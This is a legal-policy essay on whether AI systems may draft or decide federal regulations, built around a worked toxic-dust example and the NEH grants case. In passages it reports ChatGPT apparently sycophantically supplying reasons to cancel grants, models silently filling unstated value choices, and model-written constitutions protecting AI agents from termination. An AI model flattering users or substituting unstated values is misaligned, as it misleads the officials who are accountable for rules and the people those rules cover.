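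Language models create a larger difficulty for the 2017 argument, which assumed that people would write the possible rules because algorithms could not. Language software of the time could fill in factual statements but could not, in the article's words, generate "complete thoughts de novo". At the Transportation Department's demonstration, Gemini drafted the case for a rule from a topic alone.

In the truck example, an optimizing program that chooses a stopping distance has to weigh crashes against the cost of brakes, so it needs a value for each avoided crash. If the Department leaves that value blank, the program stops and someone has to decide. A language model can choose a distance without it. Given only the statute's words, a distance that "protects road users at reasonable cost", it can return 250 feet with a fluent justification. That choice settles how much safety is worth, but the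 model may not state the value anywhere, and the staff may not notice that there was a choice to make. The model's mathematical training objectives concern predicting text and following instructions, not weighing crashes against the cost of brakes.

The comparison with a thermometer holds for some uses of a language model. A model can count the crash reports that mention brake failure, and staff can check a sample of the reports. But when it is used to decide which costs are "reasonable", staff have no correct answer to check its output against. Careful instructions could settle more of these choices in advance, but the model would still produce an answer without them.

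None of this makes a statute unconstitutional under the intelligible principle test, which judges apply to what Congress wrote, not to the instructions that someone later gives to software. Language models will work from vague instructions, which removes a safeguard that Coglianese and Lehr could take for granted in 2017, but the doctrine never required it.

Their article also covered agencies that adopt machine learning without express permission from Congress. For those agencies, its argument rested partly on *Chevron* and the expectation that courts would rarely find an agency's reading of its own statute unreasonable. Since *Loper Bright*, judges decide for themselves whether the statute allows an agency to use machine learning.

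### Guidance and recipient

If Congress amended the Clean Air Act only by replacing "the Administrator" with the name of an AI system, the statute would still contain an intelligible principle, because its guidance would be the same sentence that the Court upheld in *Whitman*. The amendment would also remove the official whom the President appoints and whom Congress can question, but the intelligible principle test does not take that change into account.

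In both 1935 cases, Congress had granted power to the President, the country's most visible elected official, and the Supreme Court still struck down the grants because the statutes gave him too little guidance. These cases also show that whether a statute gives enough guidance is a separate question from whether the recipient may hold the power.

The Supreme Court kept the public and private nondelegation doctrines apart in *Consumers' Research*, where the challengers also objected to the private company that helps the FCC calculate its charge. According to the official summary of the decision, the two doctrines "do not operate on the same axis". Congress violates the public doctrine by authorizing an agency to legislate, and the private doctrine by allowing bodies outside government to govern. Lower courts are still applying the private doctrine to a horseracing statute, in cases that the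 justices sent back to them after the decision, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

The appeals court in *Consumers' Research* reasoned that two lawful delegations could be unlawful in combination because together they made it hard to tell who was responsible for the charge. The justices rejected that theory. If they reasoned the same way about AI, a challenger would have to show that either the statute's vagueness or the choice of recipient was unconstitutional by itself. That would make the democratic objection harder to raise in court, since much of the worry about AI rulemaking is that broad grants and unaccountable recipients make each other worse.

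When Coglianese and Lehr wrote, no court had ruled on whether a legislature may delegate rulemaking power to a machine, and they acknowledged that the law had always assumed a human recipient. They thought judges would accept delegation to an algorithm more readily than to a private company, because an algorithm has no interests of its own and officials can reject its output or switch it off. They would even have allowed a system to issue the best-scoring rule immediately, because officials had supplied both the objective and the list of possible rules. Officials have not supplied both when a language model writes its own options and decides what counts as a reasonable cost.

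## What instructions would bind an AI system that drafts rules

Judges applying the intelligible principle test to a phrase such as "reasonable cost" ask whether Congress set a policy and some boundaries. But whoever drafts a rule under that phrase needs a number, which the phrase doesn't supply. An invented example shows how much of the policy is still open.

### One phrase, three limits

Suppose Congress tells the Secretary of Labor to limit workers' exposure to a toxic dust to a level that "protects workers' health at reasonable cost". Unlike the Clean Air Act's soot provision, this statute would let the agency weigh costs. It would almost certainly survive a nondelegation challenge, since the Supreme Court has upheld vaguer standards.

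The Department's economists compare three limits, in micrograms per cubic meter of air, with having no limit. To compare deaths with dollars, they assign a value to each death prevented, which is the amount worth spending to reduce many small risks enough that one fewer person is likely to die. They multiply that value by the number of deaths a limit prevents, then subtract the limit's cost. For example, the limit of 8 prevents 45 deaths and costs $300 million, so at $13 million per death its net benefit is 45 × $13 million − $300 million, or $285 million.

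| Limit | Cost | Deaths prevented | Net benefit at $6m per death | At $13m | At $30m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 10 | $100m | 20 | **$20m** | $160m | $500m |
| 8 | $300m | 45 | −$30m | **$285m** | $1,050m |
| 6 | $800m | 65 | −$410m | $45m | **$1,150m** |

The best limit is 10 at the lowest value, 8 at the middle one and 6 at the highest. The choice switches at two points. Tightening the limit from 10 to 8 costs another $200 million and prevents another 25 deaths, which is $8 million per death. Going from 8 to 6 costs another $500 million for 20 more deaths, or $25 million each. Anyone who values a prevented death at between $8 million and $25 million should therefore choose 8. (Below $5 million, even the limit of 10 isn't worth its cost.)

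A drafter who takes "reasonable" to mean that benefits exceed costs can defend any of the three limits, because all of them meet that test when each prevented death is valued at $13 million. A preamble could truthfully report, next to that value, that the limit of 6 costs an average of about $12.3 million per death prevented. Readers might not notice that the last 20 deaths cost $25 million each to prevent.

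If the dust causes cancers that kill people 20 years later, an economist may also discount those deaths against the costs that employers pay now. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, $13 million falls to about $7.2 million, and the best limit is 10 instead of 8. At 7 percent, it falls to about $3.4 million, and the best choice is no limit.

### Who set the value

Congress could have written a value into the statute, the Secretary could have chosen one or followed a figure from the White House, an economist could have copied one from the last rule, or an employee could have typed one into the prompt. If none of them did, a language model can still recommend a limit. It might use a value that was common in its training data, or it might take the tone of the prompt as a sign that the Secretary wants light regulation. In either case, the draft could present a limit of 8 or 10 as what the statute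 requires.

Human drafters also fill such gaps with their own values, but a Secretary can ask an economist where a number came from, and the economist's colleagues may argue for another. A single model working for many agencies could bring the same unstated value to all their rules. But AI can also repeat the calculation for dozens of values in minutes and show the Secretary where the answer changes, a step that overworked staff may skip. Whether a model does this depends largely on its instructions.

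Long instructions are not necessarily binding ones. DOGE's lengthy prompt for SweetREX still left the model to weigh a regulation's costs against its benefits.

### What a binding instruction would contain

The Secretary does not have to wait for Congress to fill the gap. The dust statute is valid, so the Secretary may decide what "reasonable" means under it and could record that decision in a written instruction to the AI system. The instruction would need at least six elements.

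The first instruction states the rule's **purpose**, which is the harm it should reduce. "Prevent deaths from dust exposure" is clearer than "protect health", but it can be too narrow. A model that counts only deaths will ignore workers who survive with damaged lungs, and their injuries might justify a stricter limit.

A list of **permitted and forbidden factors** keeps the draft within the statute. The model may consider employers' costs for the dust rule but not for the soot limit. However, a forbidden factor can still influence the draft indirectly. A model that must ignore cost might call a strict limit "impractical" or find more faults in the studies that support it. The list also doesn't specify how much weight to give each permitted factor.

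**Weights**, such as $13 million per death and a discount rate of 3 percent, do that. They determine the choice in the table, but they can lead to a bad choice if officials approve a figure without knowing how it affects the result. Instead of fixing weights in advance, officials can require the system to return value choices to them. The model would then report that 10 is best at values from $5 million to $8 million per death, 8 from there to $25 million, and 6 above that. The Secretary would only have to decide which range is right. This works less well when a value choice looks technical, as the discount rate does, because the model may not identify it as a choice to return.

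**Limits on scope** determine which workplaces, substances and penalties the rule may cover. They are weakest where the draft defines its terms. For example, a draft that defines "workplace" to exclude farms changes the policy even if it leaves the limit of 8 unchanged.

**Required alternatives** keep the system from presenting the option it recommends alone or next to obviously bad ones. The dust instruction would require an analysis of no limit, 10, 8 and 6. But the list can omit a better option. Suppose a limit of 7 would cost $450 million and prevent 57 deaths. At $13 million per death, its net benefit would be $291 million, slightly more than the $285 million for 8. Nobody would know this unless someone had asked about 7.

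Finally, **conditions for stopping** specify when the system should hand the work back. It could sensibly stop when the evidence is uncertain enough to change the answer. For example, if a limit of 8 prevented 35 deaths instead of 45, its net benefit at $13 million would fall to $155 million, below the $160 million for a limit of 10. If the system stops too often, staff learn to click "continue" by habit, but if it has to be certain of a problem before stopping, it may never stop.

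Even a complete instruction binds a language model less reliably than a formula binds a spreadsheet. The model may misinterpret the instruction, skip part of it in a long task or give a different answer the next day. Agencies can reduce this risk by moving whatever instructions they can into ordinary software. A spreadsheet can apply the Secretary's $13 million to every option, so that the model goes back to drafting text for the winning limit and no longer recommends one. Purpose and scope are harder to put into software because they depend on the meaning of words, so the agency would need audits to check whether the model followed them.

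### Limits borrowed from administrative law

Administrative lawyers have long worked on how to instruct agents who know more than the people instructing them. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, proposes using some of their methods when people delegate decisions to AI. The paper is about how companies and regulators govern AI itself, but its proposals apply fairly well to rulemaking.

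People should delegate rulemaking to an AI system only for specific purposes and with guidance like an intelligible principle. They should reserve some subjects for human decision, or at least for close human direction. Caputo's examples are the thresholds for critical risks and the military use of autonomous AI. The system would also have procedural duties to consider the evidence, take account of public input and give its true reasons rather than a justification made up afterwards.

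Caputo applies this to a company that must decide when a new AI model is risky enough to need a full safety evaluation. An AI system could research and propose the threshold under clear guidance, but an accountable person might still have to accept or reject it. The dust limit could be set the same way, with the AI system recommending a limit and the Secretary accountable for accepting or rejecting it.

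The proposal's weak point is its standard for guidance. Caputo asks for guidance that is "sufficiently clear", but the constitutional test it is modeled on accepts wording as vague as "reasonable cost". That test also works alongside other controls on human agencies, such as presidential appointment and questioning by Congress, which do not apply directly to an AI system. Officials who borrow the test for AI should make it stricter and specify at least who chooses the weights.

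The duty to give reasons is more promising. Caputo suggests that researchers could establish a model's true reasons more reliably than anyone can establish a human agency's, by studying the model's internal workings or monitoring the reasoning it writes out before answering. This is possible in principle, but the methods are still imperfect, since written reasoning can leave out what actually drove the answer. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and does not provide rules for deciding when to delegate.

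### What models add when instructions leave gaps

An April 2026 experiment gives some idea of what different models write under the same loose instructions. In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had six families of language models draft constitutions for an imaginary nation of AI agents. In each of 40 sessions, one model played every member of a small assembly, including an idealist, a pragmatist and a libertarian. The characters proposed, debated and voted on articles. The sessions produced 627 clauses, which the researchers sorted into 11 themes.

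The drafts shared a core that included protection from arbitrary termination and a right to fair procedures, but each model family also had its own recurring emphasis. Freedom of thought and expression made up 50 percent of the clauses from the model by Z-AI, a Chinese developer, and 12 percent of those from OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Prohibitions and harm made up about 20 percent of the clauses from DeepSeek and Gemini, compared with around 8 percent for Mistral and Z-AI. Two of the researchers independently coded a sample and agreed on the theme of only 64 percent of clauses, so small differences between families mean little, but the gap between 50 and 12 percent is large.

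The drafts also had gaps that matter in legal texts. Of the 86 clauses about ending an agent's existence, only 18 specified who could do it. In a separate count, 27 clauses required "due process" or something similar without naming anyone to provide it. The equivalent in the dust rule would be an exemption "after appropriate review" with no reviewer named. Provisions about humans appeared in only 13 sessions, partly because the brief described humans as visitors at most. Ricaud and Galushko conclude that whoever convenes such a process has to write human accountability into the brief.

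Even the order of the files had an effect. The character whose file came first alphabetically, an expert on digital rights, supplied 36 percent of the clauses that the researchers could trace to a proposal. The other debaters who took part in every session supplied about 15 percent each. When an agency gives a model a set of studies, their order might similarly affect the draft, even if no one intended it as an instruction.

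These results don't show that Gemini and GPT would choose different dust limits. The models were writing a fictional constitution for AI agents, with no statute, evidence or costs to constrain them. The researchers ran only four or eight sessions per model family, and most of the models were small or already dated at the time. A detailed instruction might remove much of the difference between families. An agency could easily test this by giving the dust example to several models, first with only the statute's words and then with the full instruction.

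### Instructions from vendors and the White House

A model receives instructions from its developer as well as from the agency. Developers train their models to follow general rules of conduct, and some publish them, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published on October 29, 2026, to announce the latest version, says that models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgment when their instructions don't settle a question. In the dust rule, the instructions don't settle what counts as "reasonable cost", and Congress asked for the Secretary's judgment on that question.

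The Model Spec ranks those who may instruct a model. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An agency that builds a drafting tool would be a developer, and its staff would be users. Congress has no rank. A statute affects the model as text someone supplies or as a law the model should not help break. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the new version's highest-ranking rules put more emphasis on preventing violations of "applicable laws", but choosing 10 instead of 8 would not violate any law.

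Some of OpenAI's rules would help a Secretary. Models should approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks for a particular perspective, and should not infer one from what people seem to want to hear. That would reduce the risk of sycophancy in a tool like SweetREX. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. A model that followed this warning would show the Secretary the switching points instead of picking a value. But OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). Staff can also override many of the defaults, for instance by asking for the strongest possible case for 10.

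OpenAI's reason for ranking instructions this way is partly democratic. *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that if models obeyed only instructions that fit OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be judging morality on a very broad scale. That is a good argument against letting a model overrule the Secretary. It is less useful when the Secretary hasn't made a decision, because the model's training still affects what it writes.

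The White House sets instructions for AI systems through procurement. OMB director Russell Vought issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), to carry out President Trump's executive order on "woke AI". It requires agencies to put two principles into new contracts for language models. Models must be truthful, which includes acknowledging uncertainty, and must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favor "ideological dogmas". Agencies can ask vendors about the hidden instructions and content filters they use, and can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

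The dust rule needs truthfulness about uncertain evidence. Neutrality is harder to apply, because choosing either $6 million or $30 million is a value judgment and the memorandum does not define "ideological dogmas". Suppose Congress had also told the Secretary to consider whether the dust mostly harms immigrant workers. A vendor worried about its contract might train its model to play down such questions. Vought allows judgments that a user asks for, so staff could still request the analysis, but only if they knew it was missing.

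In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, drafted a standard contract clause to settle conflicts between its own instructions and vendors' rules. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have overridden vendors' policies and barred AI systems from refusing work because of those policies. It also named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of dogma. The draft followed a dispute in which the AI developer Anthropic objected to letting the government use its models for any lawful purpose, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). The draft did not require vendors to retrain their models, so it would have left in place any values the models learned in training.

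GSA proposed a milder version in June and took comments until August 3. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, report that it drops the ban on refusals, the license for any lawful purpose and the reference to diversity. But the duty of neutrality became stricter, because contractors would have to "ensure" it instead of making commercial efforts, and the government could test models against standards that it need not reveal in advance. Vendors might then adjust their models to avoid what they guess the current administration will call biased, which could affect how a model describes the evidence for a rule.

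### Which instruction prevails

The statute takes legal precedence over an OMB memorandum, a contract, or a company's rules of conduct, none of which can amend an act of Congress. If the statute required the Secretary to consider immigrant workers and the final rule ignored them because the model had left them out, a court could strike the rule down.

Inside the AI system, the order is nearly the reverse. The developer's training comes first, then the developer's standing rules, then the agency's prompt, which may or may not include the statute. This usually does no harm, because most of these instructions are compatible and OpenAI, for one, wants its models to respect the law. In a direct conflict, the agency's lawyers can compare the draft with a clear text.

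Giving the statute priority over other instructions helps least where its words allow several answers. All three dust limits arguably fit "reasonable cost", so a model that picks one based on its training violates no higher instruction, and a judge who compares the rule with the statute may find nothing wrong. The value may also change when the vendor replaces the model, perhaps between the proposed rule and the final one. GSA's June proposal would require 30 days' notice of a planned replacement, but notice helps only if the agency knows which choices the old model was making. If the Secretary has written down $13 million, a new model should use the same figure, and anyone who thinks it is wrong can ask the Secretary about it.

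## Who may exercise rulemaking power, and whether it can be passed on

The Secretary of Labor can instruct an AI system on the dust limit because Congress gave the Secretary the power to set it. The President nominated the Secretary, and the Senate confirmed the nomination. The Constitution requires this kind of appointment for anyone who issues binding regulations, and the law also limits how far a Secretary can delegate the decision.

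### Why a rule needs an officer

Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the President nominates "Officers of the United States" and the Senate confirms them. Congress may let the President, the courts or department heads appoint inferior, or lower-ranking, officers without Senate confirmation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), the clause is meant to ensure that the people who execute the law answer to elected officials, who answer to the public.

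The Supreme Court applied the Appointments Clause to rulemaking in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). Congress had created the Federal Election Commission and let its own leaders choose four of the six voting members. The Court held that anyone who exercises "significant authority" under federal law must be an officer, and that making regulations exercises such authority. The commission therefore could not make rules with members picked by Congress, but it could still gather and publish information, because a congressional committee could do the same.

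In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Court held that in-house judges at the Securities and Exchange Commission were officers because they held continuing positions established by law and ran hearings much as ordinary judges do. The agency's staff had selected them, so an investment adviser whom one of them had punished won a new hearing before someone else, without having to show that the first judge had decided wrongly. A company challenging a rule on the same grounds would not have to show that the rule was bad either.

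An inferior officer also needs a superior who can overrule him. *United States v. Arthrex* (2021) concerned patent judges who could cancel a patent without review by the head of the patent office. The Court held that officers of their rank could not make final decisions for the executive branch, and it gave the head of the office the power to review their decisions, though he did not have to review every one.

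*Kennedy v. Braidwood* (2025) applied the same reasoning to a panel of 16 volunteer experts who rate preventive health care, such as cancer screening. Insurers must cover, free of charge to patients, the services the panel rates highly. Congress had called the members independent, which suggested that nobody supervised them. The Court held, six to three, that they were inferior officers with a lawful superior, because the Health Secretary can dismiss them at will and can review and block a recommendation before it binds insurers. If the Secretary does nothing, the recommendation takes effect.

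A Secretary may therefore leave a subordinate's decision standing without having read it. This does not establish that an agency may do the same with an AI system's decision, because the members of the health panel were officers whom the Secretary had appointed. A superior's power to review explains why they could be *inferior* officers, but it does not turn someone who holds no office into an officer.

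In June 2026 the Supreme Court strengthened the President's control over these officials. It held in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three, that Congress may not limit the President to firing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) "for cause". The decision overruled a 1935 precedent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) quotes Chief Justice Roberts as writing that the FTC "unquestionably exercises executive power" and that the President must therefore control it. Roberts accepted that some offices carry no executive power and gave the federal courts and the Federal Reserve as examples, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*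 (2026). But the Federal Reserve also writes binding rules for banks, so it is hard to say where this exception ends.

An AI system might provide the obedience this theory calls for, since a President could rewrite its instructions or switch it off, and it would not leak to the press or stall. But the Constitution assumes more than obedience. Officers swear an oath to support it, receive a commission from the President, and can be removed through impeachment. These provisions make little sense for a language model. If the Senate confirmed one, it is unclear which system would hold the office after the vendor's next update. No court has had to rule that an officer must be human, but it would be strange to read these provisions as letting a model qualify.

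Caputo places *Slaughter* in a line of recent decisions, including *Loper Bright*, that move authority to institutions the public can identify and hold responsible. A rule that no official had decided on would go against this trend, even if the rule were good.

### What an officer may hand over

Officers cannot do all the work themselves, and the law does not require them to. The leading case on how much they may delegate is *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC*, a 2004 D.C. Circuit decision. Congress had told the FCC to decide which parts of their networks large local telephone companies must lease to competitors. The FCC left much of that decision to state regulators, who were to judge in each market whether competitors could manage without a lease.

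The judges struck this down. They presumed that an agency may pass power to its own subordinates unless Congress has indicated otherwise, but may not pass it to anyone outside the agency unless Congress has authorized it. They objected that Congress had given the decision to the FCC, and that if others made it, the public would find it harder to tell whom to blame. This objection did not depend on state regulators being incompetent or self-interested, since they are public officials who know their local markets.

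Outsiders may still gather facts and give advice, including advice on policy, provided that the agency makes the decision. An agency may also make someone else's approval a reasonable condition of its own approval, for example by requiring an applicant to get a local permit first. The judges warned that an agency may not "rubber-stamp" an outsider's decision and call it advice. A vague promise that the agency keeps the final say would not make the arrangement lawful.

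Three of the four AI roles can fit within these limits. In the truck example, an assistant gathers facts, and a drafter stays within the limits if the Secretary of Transportation has already chosen 250 feet. A recommender gives policy advice, which the Secretary may accept. A decider makes the decision that Congress gave to the Secretary, which an ordinary statute does not permit.

The agency's lawyers might argue that the more generous presumption for subordinates should apply to the system because it runs on the agency's computers under the agency's instructions. That presumption makes sense for people whom the agency hires, supervises and can discipline, and it is doubtful that software qualifies merely because the agency operates it. Even for human subordinates, the presumption does not settle who may issue a rule. In 2016 a career official at the Food and Drug Administration signed the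 rule that brought e-cigarettes under federal tobacco law. Vaping businesses sued, arguing that only an officer could issue it. The D.C. Circuit avoided the question in *Moose Jooce v. FDA* (2020) because the agency's Commissioner had since ratified the rule, which cured any defect.

An agency could likewise try to rescue an AI-issued rule by having an official ratify it. But the official would then have to decide whether the rule was right, so the system would only have made a recommendation, which took effect too early, before the official had approved it.

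### From coal to horseracing

When the outsider is private, the private nondelegation doctrine applies, which sounds stricter. It allows the government to use private help only if the helper works under an agency with "authority and surveillance" over it. The Congressional Research Service traces the doctrine to two cases about coal.

In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), a statute set miners' minimum wages and maximum hours according to agreements between the largest producers and the mine workers. Smaller producers had to comply with terms their competitors had negotiated. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". Congress then had boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or modify. The Court upheld that version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940).

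The power to modify rules mattered again in disputes over horseracing. In 2020 Congress authorized a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The FTC had to approve any proposed rule consistent with the statute, and could not rewrite a rule because it preferred a different policy. In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit appeals court held that this put the private body in charge. Congress amended the statute within weeks so that the FTC could repeal, add to or change the rules. The Sixth Circuit upheld the amended law in 2023, and in 2024 the Fifth Circuit agreed that the amendment had fixed the problem with rulemaking.

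The result changed because the FTC gained the legal power to write a different rule, whether or not it used that power. Before 2022, it could not legally substitute its own policy. An AI drafting tool would pass this test easily, since a Secretary is always free to rewrite a draft. But the test is weak because it covers only legal power. A department that has lost its lawyers may be legally free to write a different rule and have nobody available to do it.

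The two courts still disagree about enforcement. The Authority can investigate, fine and sue people without first asking the FTC. Its penalties take effect at once unless an administrative law judge or the FTC suspends them during an appeal. The Fifth Circuit held that the FTC's review comes too late to make the Authority subordinate to the FTC, partly because people may settle before the FTC sees the case. The Sixth Circuit upheld the enforcement powers. The challengers there had attacked the whole statute, so they had to show that no application of it could be valid. The court reasoned that the FTC could still use its own rulemaking power to require the Authority to get permission before any enforcement action. By September 2026, both sides of the dispute had requests for review pending at the Supreme Court.

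The Fifth Circuit's worry applies to any plan under which an AI system issues rules first and officials review them later. Suppose a system shortens the required stopping distance in January and the Secretary restores the old one in December. By then a manufacturer may have paid to redesign its brakes, and it will not get that money back when the rule is corrected. The Sixth Circuit's approach would be more favorable to such a plan, at least until there was evidence of how it worked in practice. For rulemaking, I side with the Fifth Circuit on this point, because a regulation affects everyone it covers from the day it takes effect.

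### Approval by silence

The Supreme Court most recently addressed private parties helping agencies in *Consumers' Research*. The Universal Service Administrative Company, a private nonprofit corporation, estimates how much the FCC's telephone subsidies will cost and how much revenue carriers will earn. The FCC uses these figures to set the charge carriers must pay. It also appoints the company's board, approves its budget and may revise its projections.

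The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamps the company's work. The Court answered that it is enough if the company's recommendations cannot take effect without the agency's "say-so, regardless of how freely given". The FCC can give this say-so by doing nothing, because under its regulations the projections it publishes count as approved if the commissioners take no action within 14 days. That rule was in place when the Court upheld the arrangement.

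An agency might want to adopt AI drafts the same way, with each draft becoming law unless an official objects within two weeks. *Consumers' Research* gives the idea some support, and so does *Braidwood*, where the Health Secretary could also approve by staying silent. But the company's job, supplying estimates for a calculation, is much narrower than a drafter's. The FCC's regulations forbid it to make policy or interpret unclear provisions, and require it to ask the Commission when the rules do not cover a situation. A language model given an unclear phrase will often just supply a meaning and continue.

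The FCC had also adopted the system for calculating the charge through its own rulemaking, so when the commissioners stay silent each quarter, they complete a decision they had largely made already. A new regulation has no such earlier decision behind it. The APA requires the agency to consider the comments and publish its reasons, and officials who let a regulation take effect by doing nothing for 14 days would not meet either requirement.

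Officials' silence could be enough to approve some routine updates. If the Secretary of Labor had adopted, after public comment, a formula for raising fines with inflation, an AI system could do the arithmetic each January and officials could let the result stand. Silence would not be enough if the system were choosing between dust limits of 8 and 10, because nobody would have decided how much preventing a death is worth.

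### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

None of these cases involved AI. The first major ruling on officials who let a language model make their judgments came on May 7, 2026, and concerned grants rather than regulations. In April 2025 the government had ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) to scholars, writers and institutions. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, federal judge Colleen McMahon (2026) used emails, spreadsheets and testimony to reconstruct how the government chose which grants to end.

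Congress gave authority over NEH grants to the agency's Chairperson, who acts with the advice of a council of private citizens. After President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), NEH staff rated recent grants by how closely they related to DEI. Then two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, arrived. Neither had worked in government or reviewed humanities projects before. Fox used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked as unrelated to DEI.

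Fox pasted a short description of each grant into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with "Yes" or "No" and explain its answer in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither man read the grant applications.

ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a whaling museum's plan for an "inclusive" exhibit around a whale skeleton, and for an edition of the surviving laws of ancient Rome. It flagged a series of talks on Chinese American veterans, but not a program for veterans and other West Texans to discuss books about war. McMahon suspected sycophancy, writing that it would "hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that its users wanted reasons to cancel grants, and had supplied them.

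Fox copied the answers into the spreadsheets that DOGE used to select grants. Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, received the lists but did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations. He could see that some made no sense, and on April 1 he emailed DOGE to ask it to spare grants whose stated rationale showed no connection to DEI, while conceding that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his request. DOGE staff then wrote the termination letters, typed McDonald's signature on them and sent them from an email address outside the agency.

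The government at first gave the court 27 documents as its complete record of the decision, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. The plaintiffs learned about it only after McMahon ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more documents.

The government claimed that McDonald had been the final decision-maker, but McMahon found that the evidence allowed only the opposite conclusion. DOGE had made the decisions, and McDonald's signature was a "fig leaf". No statute gave DOGE any power over NEH grants. The President's executive orders could not supply that power, and their own terms allowed DOGE only to advise.

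The government also argued that any discrimination in the labels came from ChatGPT. McMahon compared this argument to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it". DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers. Neither Fox nor the government could identify a grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation. McMahon called ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument" and concluded that its classifications became "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

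McMahon held that the terminations violated the First Amendment because they punished grantees for their viewpoints, and that they violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because they singled out projects about particular races, religions and sexes. She also held that they were *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the legal powers of the people who carried them out. She permanently barred the government from enforcing them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026).

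### What carries over to regulations

A district court's ruling does not bind other judges, and much of this one depends on the facts of the case. A rule on truck brakes, for example, would seldom raise the same questions of free speech or race. McMahon also did not decide whether relying on ChatGPT's answers was arbitrary and capricious. Recent Supreme Court orders had made it doubtful that a district court could hear that kind of claim about grants, and the plaintiffs had already won on other grounds. Challenges to regulations do not raise the same doubt about jurisdiction, so a judge reviewing an AI-written rule would probably have to answer the question McMahon left undecided.

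Two of her conclusions would matter for rules. Officials are responsible for what they adopt from an AI system, and the right official must be the one to adopt it. If McDonald had typed the same prompt himself, read the answers and freely decided to end the same grants, the terminations would still have violated the First Amendment and equal protection, but there would have been no basis for arguing that DOGE had usurped his power. The ruling therefore does not prohibit an officer from relying on AI.

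Discounting McDonald's approval is harder to reconcile with *Consumers' Research*. If an agency's approval counts "regardless of how freely given", perhaps McDonald's should have counted too. The difference is that the FCC could have revised its helper's figures but chose not to, while McDonald tried to save some of the grants and failed. On this reading, the law distinguishes an official who declines to use a power from one who has lost it. That gives officials considerable freedom to approve drafts without opening them, at least under the private nondelegation doctrine. The warning against rubber-stamping in *U.S. Telecom* is stricter because it depends on whom Congress chose to make the decision.

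*Slaughter* further weakens the position of someone like McDonald. A President can now dismiss nearly any agency head who refuses to sign an AI system's draft, and appoint someone who will. A named official would still have made the decision and could be questioned about it, but officials have less reason to resist a bad draft.

Ascher (2026) concludes in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* that language models are tools and that agencies should not treat them as decision-makers. He would limit agencies to uses that let accountable officials "meaningfully review and validate" the output. This goes further than McMahon's ruling, which did not set a general standard of review for AI, but it is a sensible policy for an agency that wants its rules upheld in court.

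### Tool, employee, contractor or delegate

"Tool" is the best description of an AI system for deciding who is responsible. Officials are responsible for the rules they write with a word processor, and after the NEH case it would be risky for them to blame ChatGPT. The description is less helpful for explaining where a decision came from. Fox left the meaning of DEI open, and ChatGPT filled it in, grant by grant. An official who thinks of the system as a mere tool may not look for such choices.

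An agency could instead describe the system as something like an employee, since it does work that junior staff used to do. This would help the agency under *U.S. Telecom*, which favors passing work to subordinates. But employees can be questioned under oath, disciplined and prosecuted, and they can object to an unlawful instruction or report it. An agency that claims the legal advantages of having a subordinate should have to show what replaces those safeguards. The government has chosen convenient labels in court before. In one case it argued that DOGE was an agency, so that DOGE could lend staff to other departments, but declined to call it one under laws that would have required DOGE to disclose records.

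Comparing an AI system to a contractor draws attention to the vendor, a company that built and maintains the model and has interests of its own. Agencies have long hired contractors to do research and sort comments, but a 1998 statute describes some functions as so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform them, and White House guidance from 2011 lists determining the content of regulations as one of them. A contractor can support that work without taking it over. An agency that saw the system this way would also check for conflicts of interest. The Transportation Department wants to draft rules with Google's Gemini, and Google's parent company owns Waymo, whose driverless cars the department regulates. If the department hired a consultant from Google to write rules on driverless cars, it would be expected to check for a conflict, though nothing suggests that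 Gemini favors Waymo.

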